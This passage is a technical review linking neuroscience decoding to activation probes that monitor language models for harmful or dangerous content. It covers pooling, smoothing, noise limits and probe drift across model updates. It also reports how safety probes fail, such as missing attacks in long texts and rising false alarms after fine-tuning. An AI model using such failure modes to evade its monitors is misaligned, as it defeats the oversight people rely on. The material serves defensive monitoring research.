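They did not test trained probes, but the geometry suggests how to interpret one. When the quantity changes slightly, the probe's reading changes in proportion to the dot product of its weights and the curve's tangent. In the half-circle example, the weights line up with the tangent in the middle of the range and are perpendicular to it at the ends, so the reading barely changes near the ends. The weights are a compromise across the whole curve, so they don't reveal "the model's direction for danger". Some weights may not track danger at all, such as the −1 in the earlier example, which only cancels message length.

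### Small networks and control tasks

A small neural network, like the feedforward decoder in neuroscience, can fit a curved relationship, but how much this helps varies. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), on models trained on symbolic tasks, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.969 where a linear probe scored 0.961, and it recovered nothing more where the linear probe did poorly. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had 163,016 labelled transcripts for detecting false statements by large models, and found that more training data and more flexible probes both improved detection. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens.

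A flexible probe may learn the labels itself instead of reading them from the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test for this. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, the researcher gives each word a random label, drawn from the same distribution as the real ones, and trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. The probe can only get these right by memorising each word's label. Its selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

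A researcher could test a danger probe by assigning each numeral a random danger level and retraining the probe on those labels. If the probe had an R squared of 0.80 on the real labels and 0.70 on the random ones, memorising numerals could explain most of its success.

The control has to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), an activation's position in the reasoning partly predicted the label, so one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5-7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes for character counting don't need such controls, because no test word appears in the training data, so memorising words doesn't help.

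A probe can pass a control task even if the model hasn't computed the quantity. If an activation contained a person's dose and body weight separately, a small network used as the probe could work out the dose per kilogram itself and still pass, because it would fail on random labels. A probe that tracked the size of the number instead of the danger would also pass.

### Pooling over tokens

The last token may not carry everything in a long message, so many probes pool information from several tokens, much as a decoder may use spikes from several time bins. In their work on forecasting, Sarfati and colleagues compare three ways of pooling activations $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

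$$\text{mean: } \frac1N\sum_i x_i \qquad \text{attention: } \sum_i a_i x_i \qquad \text{covariance: } \frac1N\sum_i (L^\top x_i)(R^\top x_i)^\top$$

The attention weights $a_i$ come from a softmax over the dot products of each activation with a learned vector. The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ reduce each activation to a few numbers. Covariance pooling records which of these numbers rise together on the same token. Mean pooling loses this information, as *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) notes. For example, two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same mean as two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the product of the coordinates averages 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Covariance pooling gave the best-calibrated probe for one forecasting model, but the researchers chose mean and attention pooling for two others.

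Pooling across tokens has helped in some studies but not others. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the reasoning of seven models to predict whether the models' replies would be harmful. The average AUROC was 0.720 with the last token, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.925 with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each activation dimension across tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the highest token score did worse than the last token's score in every comparison. That study estimated a direction at the last token and applied it to all the other tokens, where it may not fit. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for environmental topics and max pooling for social and governance topics. A researcher therefore has to test pooling methods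 on the task at hand and train the probe with the method it will use.

Longer messages can lower a mean-pooled score and raise a max-pooled one. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token message score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.05. The maximum keeps the 5, but it also picks up noise. When scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 is typically about 1.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A graded reading based on the maximum would therefore rise as a conversation got longer, even if the danger stayed the same. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores within every fixed-length window and keeps the highest average.

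### Smoothing as a simple filter

Exponential smoothing of probe scores works like a Kalman filter with a fixed weight α on the latest score $s_j$:

$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$$

Kramár and colleagues tested a version with α = 0.5. Starting from 0, a single score of 4 raises the smoothed score to 2, while four in a row raise it to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. For a quantity that drifts at random, the Kalman filter settles into the same formula, but it derives α from the data. A value of 0.5 is right if the variance of the quantity's change per token is half the variance of the noise in the readings. If that ratio is only a hundredth, α should be about 0.1, so a danger level that changes slowly probably needs much heavier smoothing.

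In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing over a sliding window during both training and use. Their main probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that updates its memory at every token, like the recurrent decoders in neuroscience. With a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages.

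Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the sequence of readings over a response a probe trajectory. On a scale from 0 to 1, readings from single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running mean is much smoother but reacts more and more slowly. After 1,000 readings of 0, 100 readings of 1 raise it only to 0.09. The researchers instead kept the highest value so far of each number inside the probe and computed the reading from those values, so the reading could still fall as well as rise. Adding features of the trajectory, such as its trend and volatility, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217 in cases where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70. The labels were yes-or-no, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 means stronger evidence that the response will be harmful, not that the harm will be greater.

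### How far each decoder has carried over

The evidence is strongest for the simplest probes. Much of the work on flexible and time-dependent probes uses yes-or-no labels, so it is unclear how well those probes would recover a graded quantity.

| Decoder in neuroscience | Probe for language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | Difference of means | Carried over, including one probe per value |
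| Wiener filter, optimal linear estimator | Ridge regression | Carried over; can fail at the ends of a curve |
| Maximum likelihood, Bayesian decoding | Softmax over binned values | Tested on character counts and the mean of a list |
| SPUD | Nearest point on a fitted curve | Proposed for reading; fitted curves tested for steering |
| Feedforward network | Small nonlinear network | Tested, mostly on yes-or-no labels |
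| LSTM, GRU | Recurrent probe | Tested on yes-or-no labels |
| Kalman filter | Smoothed scores | Fixed smoothing tested; weights based on noise only an idea |
| MINT | Library of stored activations | Only an idea |

A version of MINT for language models would store average activations from conversations with known danger levels, then find the closest match to the activations from a new conversation. Its main advantage would be that it warns when no stored average matches well, whereas a linear probe returns a number for any activation, even one far from its training data.

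## Noise, nuisance variation and the limits of averaging

A probe's reading doesn't include an estimate of its error, which depends on everything that changes the activity while the quantity stays the same. In the brain, much of this variation is trial-to-trial noise. A neuron that fires 16 spikes on average when an animal sees a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) may fire 12 on one trial and 20 on the next. Averaging over many neurons removes some kinds of noise but not others.

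### The smallest possible error

Suppose a decoder has to estimate the grating's tilt. Let $f'$ list how much each neuron's average spike count changes when the grating turns by one degree, so that $f'$ points in the tangent direction. Let Σ be the noise covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies, and how strongly each pair varies together, while the grating stays still. Linear Fisher information combines the two:

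$$I = f'^\top \Sigma^{-1} f'$$

An unbiased linear estimate, one that is right on average, has a typical error of at least $1/\sqrt{I}$. For a single neuron, $I$ is the squared slope of its average spike count divided by the variance of the count. If the average count rises by 1 spike per degree and the variance is 4, then $I$ is 0.25 and the error is at least 2 degrees. A hundred such neurons with independent noise give an $I$ of 25 and an error of at least 0.2 degrees. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) explains that weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}f'$ reach this bound, where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance and $f'$ is the vector of slopes.

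The bound doesn't hold for biased estimates. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* describes a group of four cells whose tuning curves are nearly flat around one direction. Around that direction, the bound gives a very large error, but the error of a Bayesian decoder stays limited. Ridge probes are also biased, because the penalty pulls their readings towards the average, so a small spread in their readings doesn't guarantee a small error.

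### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Now suppose the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1. The effect depends on how the neurons respond to the grating. The table gives the smallest possible error in degrees for the same slopes and variances as before.

| Neurons | Independent noise | Correlated, all counts rise with tilt | Correlated, half rise and half fall |
|---|---|---|---|
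| 100 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

If every neuron's count rises with tilt, a decoder can't tell shared noise that raises every count from a turn of the grating, and 900 more neurons hardly help. If half the counts rise with tilt and half fall, the decoder can subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and keeps the signal.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, argued that only noise along the tangent direction limits information in this way. Write the covariance as $\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon f' f'^\top$, where ε is the variance of the noise along the tangent, in squared degrees. If $I_0$ is the information that the population would carry without this extra noise, inverting the matrix gives

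$$I = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{I} = \frac{1}{I_0} + \varepsilon$$

The second form is easier to interpret because it splits the squared error into a part that shrinks as neurons are added and a part that doesn't. With ε = 0.01, an $I_0$ of 100 gives an information of 50, and an $I_0$ of 1,000 gives 91. The information can't exceed 100 however many neurons are added, so the error never falls below 0.1 degrees, as if the grating itself jittered by that amount from trial to trial.

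Such jitter is to be expected in the cortex. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that cortical neurons get their input from a smaller population, so they receive its noise as well as its signal. If the input is wrong by a tenth of a degree, every cortical neuron responds to the same wrong tilt.

The original proof covered only particular kinds of covariance. Moosavi and colleagues extended it, showing that the covariance can always be written in the form above if neurons are added from a fixed population and information keeps rising towards a finite limit. The extra term is hard to find directly because it is probably tiny and hidden by correlations that don't limit information, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn. Experimenters therefore look for its effect by testing whether information levels off as they include more neurons.

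### Recordings that looked for the ceiling

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of four mice, over 16 sessions, as the mice watched faint gratings drift in eight directions. Information about the direction grew more slowly as the researchers included more neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the noise correlations, the information grew linearly with the number of neurons.

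They then fitted the formula above, assuming that $I_0$ grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A model with a ceiling on information did better than one without in almost all comparisons, and it implied that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95 percent of the available information. Estimates of the number of neurons in mouse V1 range from 283,000 to 655,500, so the code would be highly redundant. But each recording contained about 330 neurons, so the researchers were extrapolating to populations roughly a hundred times larger.

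In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons. From V1 activity, they could discriminate orientations with a threshold of 0.35 degrees, almost 100 times smaller than the thresholds reported for mice's behaviour. Kafashan and colleagues had inferred a threshold of about 15 degrees from one of their recordings, but with fainter, moving gratings and far fewer neurons. Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers behind the larger recordings, suspects that differences in method explain the disagreement. He said in a comment published by the Janelia institute that more neurons and more stimuli make finer differences measurable. Kafashan and colleagues suggest that slower imaging also contributes, because it adds recording noise, which makes information level off later.

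Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed part of the larger dataset, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice and about 1,000 trials per degree of tilt. They split the information into contributions from separate noise directions:

$$I_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|f'|^2\cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the noise variance along direction *i*, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that direction and the tangent. The variance along the noisiest directions grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but so does $|f'|^2$, so each of these directions contributes a fixed amount of information. Whether the total keeps growing depends on how much of the signal falls along quieter directions. In all five mice, enough of it did for information to grow without a ceiling. In one mouse, information grew roughly as $N^{0.52}$, so halving the error would take about 15 times as many neurons,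 compared with 4 times if the noise were independent.

Moosavi and colleagues also argue that earlier reports of a ceiling on information may be artefacts. A curve that levels off can fit data from a limited number of neurons even if the information would keep growing with more neurons. Rumyantsev and colleagues found saturation after reducing the activity to fewer dimensions, but the same method also produced a ceiling when Moosavi and colleagues applied it to simulated data that had none.

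Their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the power laws they fitted still hold in larger populations. Information about the grating must stop growing at some point, because the retina supplies only a limited amount. It is still unclear whether V1 has enough neurons to reach that point.

### What takes the place of noise in a language model

Repeated runs of the same message produce activations that differ only by small rounding differences, so Σ across those runs is close to zero and the formula allows almost perfect readings. This precision doesn't help someone judge how dangerous a message is, because two equally dangerous messages can have very different activations.

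Nuisance variation takes the place of noise. For example, two people who have taken the same overdose may write in different styles, at different lengths or in different languages. Sampling also adds variation. A model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so its reasoning about the same message can differ between runs, and the readings taken during that reasoning then differ too. Nuisance variation has a similar role in the simulated visual cells of *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, where stimulus properties other than the decoded one are expected to cause most of the effective noise correlations.

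Applying the theory to language models is an inference, not a published result. Let Σ be the covariance of activations across messages with the same danger. The formula for *I* still describes how well a linear probe can separate nearby danger levels in that set of messages, and the best weights cancel any nuisance variation that lies off the tangent. But no linear probe can remove variation along the tangent. If a panicked tone moves the activation exactly as an extra 1,000 milligrams would, it will raise the probe's estimate of the dose.

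Other parts of the theory don't apply to language models. A neuroscientist can try to record more neurons, but a researcher reading an activation already has all of its numbers. Researchers can instead average over tokens, layers, paraphrases or samples, but the errors in these are rarely independent. An odd phrase can affect the activations at every later token, and each layer builds on the one below, so averaging 32 layers removes less noise than averaging 32 independent neurons would.

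The distribution of the variation, and therefore Σ, also depends on which messages the researcher collected, so a probe can have a small error on questions about painkillers and a large one on questions about alcohol. Even for one set of messages, Σ is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Kafashan and colleagues say that precise estimates of noise correlations need about as many trials of the same stimulus as there are neurons, which here would mean thousands of messages at each danger level.

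A probe may be able to correct for nuisance variation that the visual cortex cannot. When noise in the retina shifts the apparent tilt of a grating, the cortex has no record of the true tilt. But the wording of a message is in the text, and the activation may represent tone separately from danger. A nonlinear probe might then detect a panicked tone and correct for it, even where a linear probe cannot, so the limit on linear readouts does not necessarily apply to every probe.

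### Regression capacity

Fisher information summarises variation by its covariance and describes only small changes around one value. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) developed a measure that avoids both simplifications. They divide the quantity into *P* levels and collect all the activity patterns at each level while everything else varies. They call each collection a manifold, but "cloud" avoids confusion with the curve that the quantity traces.

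A linear readout counts as successful if its estimate for every point in every cloud is within a tolerance δ of that cloud's label *y*:

$$|w\cdot x - y| \le \delta$$

The researchers then project the activity onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a successful readout exists for at least half of the projections, and the regression capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$. For five danger levels ($P = 5$), the capacity is 0.1 if $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 50 and 0.5 if it is 10. At the higher capacity, a downstream neuron could read the quantity from far fewer inputs.

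Capacity falls as the clouds gain dimensions. Suppose the tolerance is zero and each cloud extends in four directions. The weights must give the right value at each cloud's centre and be perpendicular to its four directions, so each cloud adds five conditions. Five clouds in general position add 25, so the readout needs 25 dimensions and the capacity is 5/25, or 0.2. If each cloud were a single point, five dimensions would be enough and the capacity would be 1.

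When the tolerance is above zero, the clouds' radius relative to the distance between their centres also matters. The readout can ignore a direction in which a cloud is thin enough to keep the estimates within the tolerance, but a larger radius uses up the tolerance sooner. Variation is easier to cancel if the clouds extend in similar directions, because the same weights then work for all of them. In the spherical case that Slatton and colleagues solved exactly, a correlation of 0.75 between corresponding directions has the same effect as halving the radius. This suggests that wording interferes less with a danger probe if it shifts activations in the same way at every danger level, though Slatton and colleagues didn't test language models.

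They applied the measure to recordings from monkeys that viewed objects of varying size and position against complex backgrounds. They divided each variable's range into 5 intervals with 15 images each. Capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position rose from the raw pixels to area V4, and again from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of visual processing. This agrees with an earlier study that trained ordinary decoders on the same recordings.

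Capacity can't replace a test on held-out data, because it depends only on whether some readout fits the points already collected. A high capacity means that a readout needs far fewer than the 75 dimensions that would normally be enough to fit any labels for 75 images. A few unusual images can lower capacity, since every point has to fall within the tolerance.

### Why removing the "noise" damages a model

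If activations were noisy samples scattered around a low-dimensional manifold, moving each one to the nearest point on the manifold should remove noise. Quemy (2026) tested this in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, using a small network to compress each activation into a few coordinates and a decoder to rebuild it from them. When the model predicted the next token from the rebuilt activation, its loss rose by 2.4 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 11 on average.

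The chart left out dimensions that the model needed. The scatter of activations around the curve for danger may look like noise to someone measuring danger, but it can carry information about the topic, the grammar and the next word. Gurnee and colleagues could edit Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count within six dimensions because they left the rest of the activation unchanged.

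Keeping the directions with the most variance doesn't solve the problem. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions hold 90 percent of the variance, yet removing the variation along them barely hurt the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which hold 99 percent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) from 29 to 269.

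Variance measures how far activations move along a direction, but the effect on the output also depends on the weights that later parts of the model apply to that direction. A coordinate that typically varies by 100 but has a weight of 0.001 changes the output by 0.1, while one that varies by 1 and has a weight of 2 changes it by 2.

Quemy also pushed activations the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the probabilities by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their influence on the output. The last figure is large partly because of how those directions were chosen, so the comparison with random directions is more informative. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5, however, variance is spread more widely,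 and the highest-variance directions roughly coincide with those that matter for prediction.

The visual cortex has a milder version of the same mismatch. In recordings by Kafashan and colleagues, the directions that held 90 percent of the noise variance contained only 59 percent of the information about drift direction. The remaining directions carried less signal but much less noise.

So running PCA on activations before fitting a danger probe may discard the information about danger. Compression can still work if it targets the quantity being measured. In all six models Quemy studied, near-normal next-token prediction required 70 to 90 percent of the available dimensions, but six coordinates at a middle layer of GPT-2 were enough to predict the model's uncertainty about the next token with an R squared of 0.72.

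### Putting an error bar on a reading

A probe's readings vary for several reasons, and each needs its own test. The procedures below are standard statistics, but using them together to put error bars on probe readings is a suggestion rather than an established practice.

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher can paraphrase the message several times while keeping the dose and the circumstances the same. Suppose five versions of the Tylenol message give danger readings of 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74. Their standard deviation, 4.5, is the typical error from wording in a single reading. Their average is 68, with a standard error of 2. If the reading comes from the model's own reasoning, the researcher should also generate several samples for each version.

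Comparing a probe's readings across paraphrases can't reveal an error that all the readings share. For example, a probe that responds only to the numeral 8,000 would give nearly identical readings for all five versions, so its error bar would be misleadingly narrow.

The probe's weights are uncertain too, because a different set of training messages would have produced different ones. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new training set at random from the existing one, with replacement, and refitting the probe. The middle 95 percent of the refitted probes' readings for a message gives an interval. Each draw should take a whole question, with all its paraphrases and samples, instead of a single row. Suppose there are 200 questions with 10 paraphrases each, and the errors of paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 rows then contain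 only as much information about the average error as 2,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 364 independent rows, so an error bar on that average that treats the rows as independent is less than half as wide as it should be. Grouping by question also matters for confidence probes, because their readings can reflect the difficulty of a question instead of the model's own doubt.

Neither method covers topics that are missing from the data. For that, the researcher has to leave out one topic at a time, such as alcohol, opioids or carbon monoxide, train on the rest and record the average error on the topic left out. The probes of Barenholtz and Tayebi Arasteh failed this kind of test on new continents and new medical topics. If the errors on held-out topics have a standard deviation of 9 points and are independent of the errors from wording, a single reading on a new topic has a typical error of

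$$\sqrt{4.5^2 + 9^2} \approx 10$$

Averaging five paraphrases lowers this to 9.2, and averaging fifty lowers it only to 9.0. The topic error has the same role as ε in the formula for neurons. Only training data from more topics or a probe that transfers better can reduce it.

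## Drift: when the encoding changes under a fixed decoder

An error bar describes a decoder's future readings only if the activity keeps encoding the quantity as it did in the training data. In the brain, the encoding often changes. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues published a study of mice running through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where a visual cue at the start showed which way to turn for a reward. They tracked hundreds of neurons over several weeks in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps guide movement by sight. On any one day, different neurons fired at different places and together covered the maze. Weeks later those neurons no longer fired in the same order, but another set covered the maze just as well.

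*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60 percent of the mouse neurons strongly tuned to location changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80 percent within 30 days, while the mice's performance and movements stayed stable. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

### How much of the drift reaches a decoder

Drift harms a linear decoder only if it has a component along the decoder's weights. Suppose a decoder adds 3 cm to its position estimate for every spike from neuron A or neuron B. If A fires four fewer spikes and B fires four more, the estimate stays the same. If both fire four fewer, it falls by 24 cm. The directions of change that don't change the estimate make up the decoder's null space, and a population's activity could in principle drift there forever without harming the decoder.

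Rule and colleagues tested this on the maze recordings. Linear decoders fitted and tested on the same day located the mouse to within 47 cm on average, compared with about 150 cm by chance. The error grew with the number of days between fitting and testing. The drift overlapped only a little with the directions that code behaviour, but much more than expected by chance. It overlapped more with the directions in which activity varied within a session.

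A single decoder fitted to several days at once did better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random by the same amount, but worse than decoders fitted to each day separately. The researchers then fitted one decoder per day and penalised changes in the weights between days. Letting the weights change by about 12 to 25 percent per session was enough to match the decoders fitted separately.

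The brain's own readout may stay accurate under drift without any repair. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) simulated a network in which only the neurons' excitability, or readiness to fire, changed from day to day. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and their preferred stimuli shift towards its own. Neurons joined and left the group that encoded the stimulus, and tuning curves moved, much as in real recordings. Decoders fitted on one day did poorly on others, but the network's built-in readout stayed accurate because no connection had changed. An experimenter's decoder can therefore fail while the animal's own readout still works. A decoder trained on many simulated days came close to the best possible accuracy, since it had to find weights that the changes in excitability didn't disturb.

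### Remedies and what each holds fixed

The most direct remedy is to collect new labelled data and refit. Rule and colleagues also tested a continuous version, the least mean squares rule, which adjusts the weights after every reading:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ is the estimate, $x$ is the activity and $\eta$ is the step size. With a high enough $\eta$, the rule did about as well as the single decoder fitted to all the days. Recalibration makes no assumption about how the neurons drift, but it needs correct labels. To provide them, someone with paralysis must stop to attempt movements on instruction, and the labels are correct only if the person really attempts those movements.

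Alignment keeps the old decoder and transforms the new activity so that the decoder can still read it. Gallego, Perich and colleagues did this in 2020 with monkeys that repeated the same reaches for up to two years. They reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions and matched moments from the same kind of reach on two days. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the axes along which the two days' activity was most strongly correlated. This method assumes that the same reach still produces the same low-dimensional path, apart from a linear transformation, and the experimenter has to know which reaches to match.

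In 2020, Alan Degenhart and colleagues published a method for brain-computer interfaces that avoids the matching. They estimated the low-dimensional space separately for each period, then rotated the new space until the electrodes that had changed least lined up with their old positions. The method doesn't require information about what the user was trying to do, but enough electrodes have to keep their relation to the shared activity.

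Other brain-computer interfaces create their own labels during use. If a user selects a letter on a screen, the system can treat that letter as the target of the cursor movements that led to it. This works as long as the decoder is good enough for the user to reach the intended letter. Another approach transforms the new activity until its overall distribution matches that of the old activity, which assumes that the user makes the same mix of movements as before. If someone spends a morning moving the cursor mostly to the right, the correction may remove a real difference in behaviour.

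Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, follow the tuning of each neuron without labels. Their adaptive decoder works as follows:

1. On the first day, use known stimuli to estimate each neuron's preferred direction.
2. On each later day, record activity without labels and measure how strongly each pair of neurons fires together. Neurons with similar preferences have higher correlations.
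3. Find the preferred directions that best explain these correlations and are also a plausible change from the previous day's estimates.
4. Decode with the new estimates, and start from them the next day.

The third step maximises a sum of two terms:

$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta\Bigl[\log g(X_t,\theta) + \sum_i \log f(\theta_i,\hat\theta_{i,t-1})\Bigr]$$

The function $g$ gives the probability of the day's activity $X_t$ if the neurons have preferred directions θ, and $f$ gives the probability that neuron *i* moved from its previous direction to the new one. Suppose a neuron with a preferred direction of 60 degrees stops firing with others near 60 and starts firing with neurons near 200. The decoder then moves its estimate of that neuron's preferred direction to about 200 degrees.

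Correlations reveal only the differences between neurons' preferred directions, so the decoder needs the previous day's estimates to determine the directions themselves. If every neuron's preferred direction rotated by the same 30 degrees overnight, the correlations would stay the same and the decoder would not detect the change. The decoder also assumes that the shape of the tuning curves, the noise and the mix of stimuli stay constant, and that neurons drift independently.

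In simulations, the adaptive decoder remained accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance, though its errors eventually accumulated. It worked better when the tuning of a few neurons jumped than when the tuning of all of them shifted slightly, because a small shift is hard to tell from noise. Micou and O'Leary tested the decoder only in simulation, but they used real recordings to estimate which kind of drift occurs. They attributed about 74 percent of the tuning changes in the parietal cortex and 58 percent in the visual cortex to jumps. The estimates are uncertain enough that the two areas may not differ.

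### What counts as drift in a language model

A language model with fixed weights gives the same activation for the same text, so its encoding doesn't drift on its own. It can change when developers fine-tune or compress the model, or when a conversation gives the same question a different context. It can also differ between token positions. For example, one direction for time horizons flips sign from one part of a prompt to another. Researchers can handle this by training a separate probe for each position.

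A shift in the inputs can look like drift even though the encoding hasn't changed. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of probes trained only on short texts. Linear probes that averaged over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks in long texts. A probe that averaged over short windows and kept the highest result missed 3 percent. The improvement came from better pooling, and refitting the old probe on the same short texts would not have helped.

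### Probes across model versions

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests a model should refuse. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

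| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Retraining the probes on the updated activations typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the direction that encoded the distinction instead of erasing the information.

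In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much less damage from heavier training. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. He then applied them to each model's chat version and to a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on new prompts. After a rotation of 30 degrees, cos 30° ≈ 87 percent of the separation remains along the old direction, which can be enough to distinguish the two groups if they were far apart.

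The choice of target explains part of the disagreement. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, and only 8 percent of those lost 0.05 or more, compared with 57 percent of the privacy probes. Duan suggests that a narrow property such as the presence of personal data may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to handle private data differently. The studies also differed in their choice of layers, with Duan testing six fixed layers, including early ones, and Tsatsos selecting the layer that worked best on the training prompts.

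Transfer is also poor for behaviour that later training creates, such as refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on the chat version as the chat version's own probes. But adding the base model's refusal direction to the chat model's activations made it refuse only 8 percent of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

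AUROC can miss a serious failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then measured the rate again after public model updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In another comparison, between two releases of a Mistral chat model, false alarms nearly vanished, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74 to 37 percent.

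A uniform shift in scores could produce a rise of this size. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15 percent, even though the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

These studies used yes-or-no labels, but such a shift would do more harm to a graded reading, because its value matters as well as its rank. For example, a danger probe might have an R squared of 0.80 and errors that average zero. If an update raises every reading by one standard deviation of the true values, R squared falls to −0.20 while the Spearman correlation stays the same.

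### Recalibration after an update

A developer can get exact pairs of activations by sending the same stored messages through the old and new versions of a model. Experimenters who align neural recordings can't do this, so they approximate such pairs by matching similar movements. Duan used exact pairs, without labels, to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, the map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70.

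That standard concerns only ranking. When Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons where they report it. For a graded probe, the equivalent would be to run stored messages with known danger levels and fit a new scale, or a new correction curve if the errors vary along the range.

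Developers can also move a probe to an unrelated model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred shared example texts, which gives models of different sizes comparable coordinates. Probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on models they had not been trained on, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the same model. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the transferred probe scored 0.52, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that simple mean-shift probes transfer best between models, matching or beating logistic regression.

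Where labels exist, refitting the probe is safer, and it may improve on the original, so an old probe can keep its original accuracy and still be worse than a new one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well probes could read information that OLMo-2-7B had to keep track of in its context. The accuracy of refitted probes rose from 79 percent on the base model to 95 percent after the first stage of chat training, then levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also found that refitted truth probes had lower error after OLMo-3's later training.

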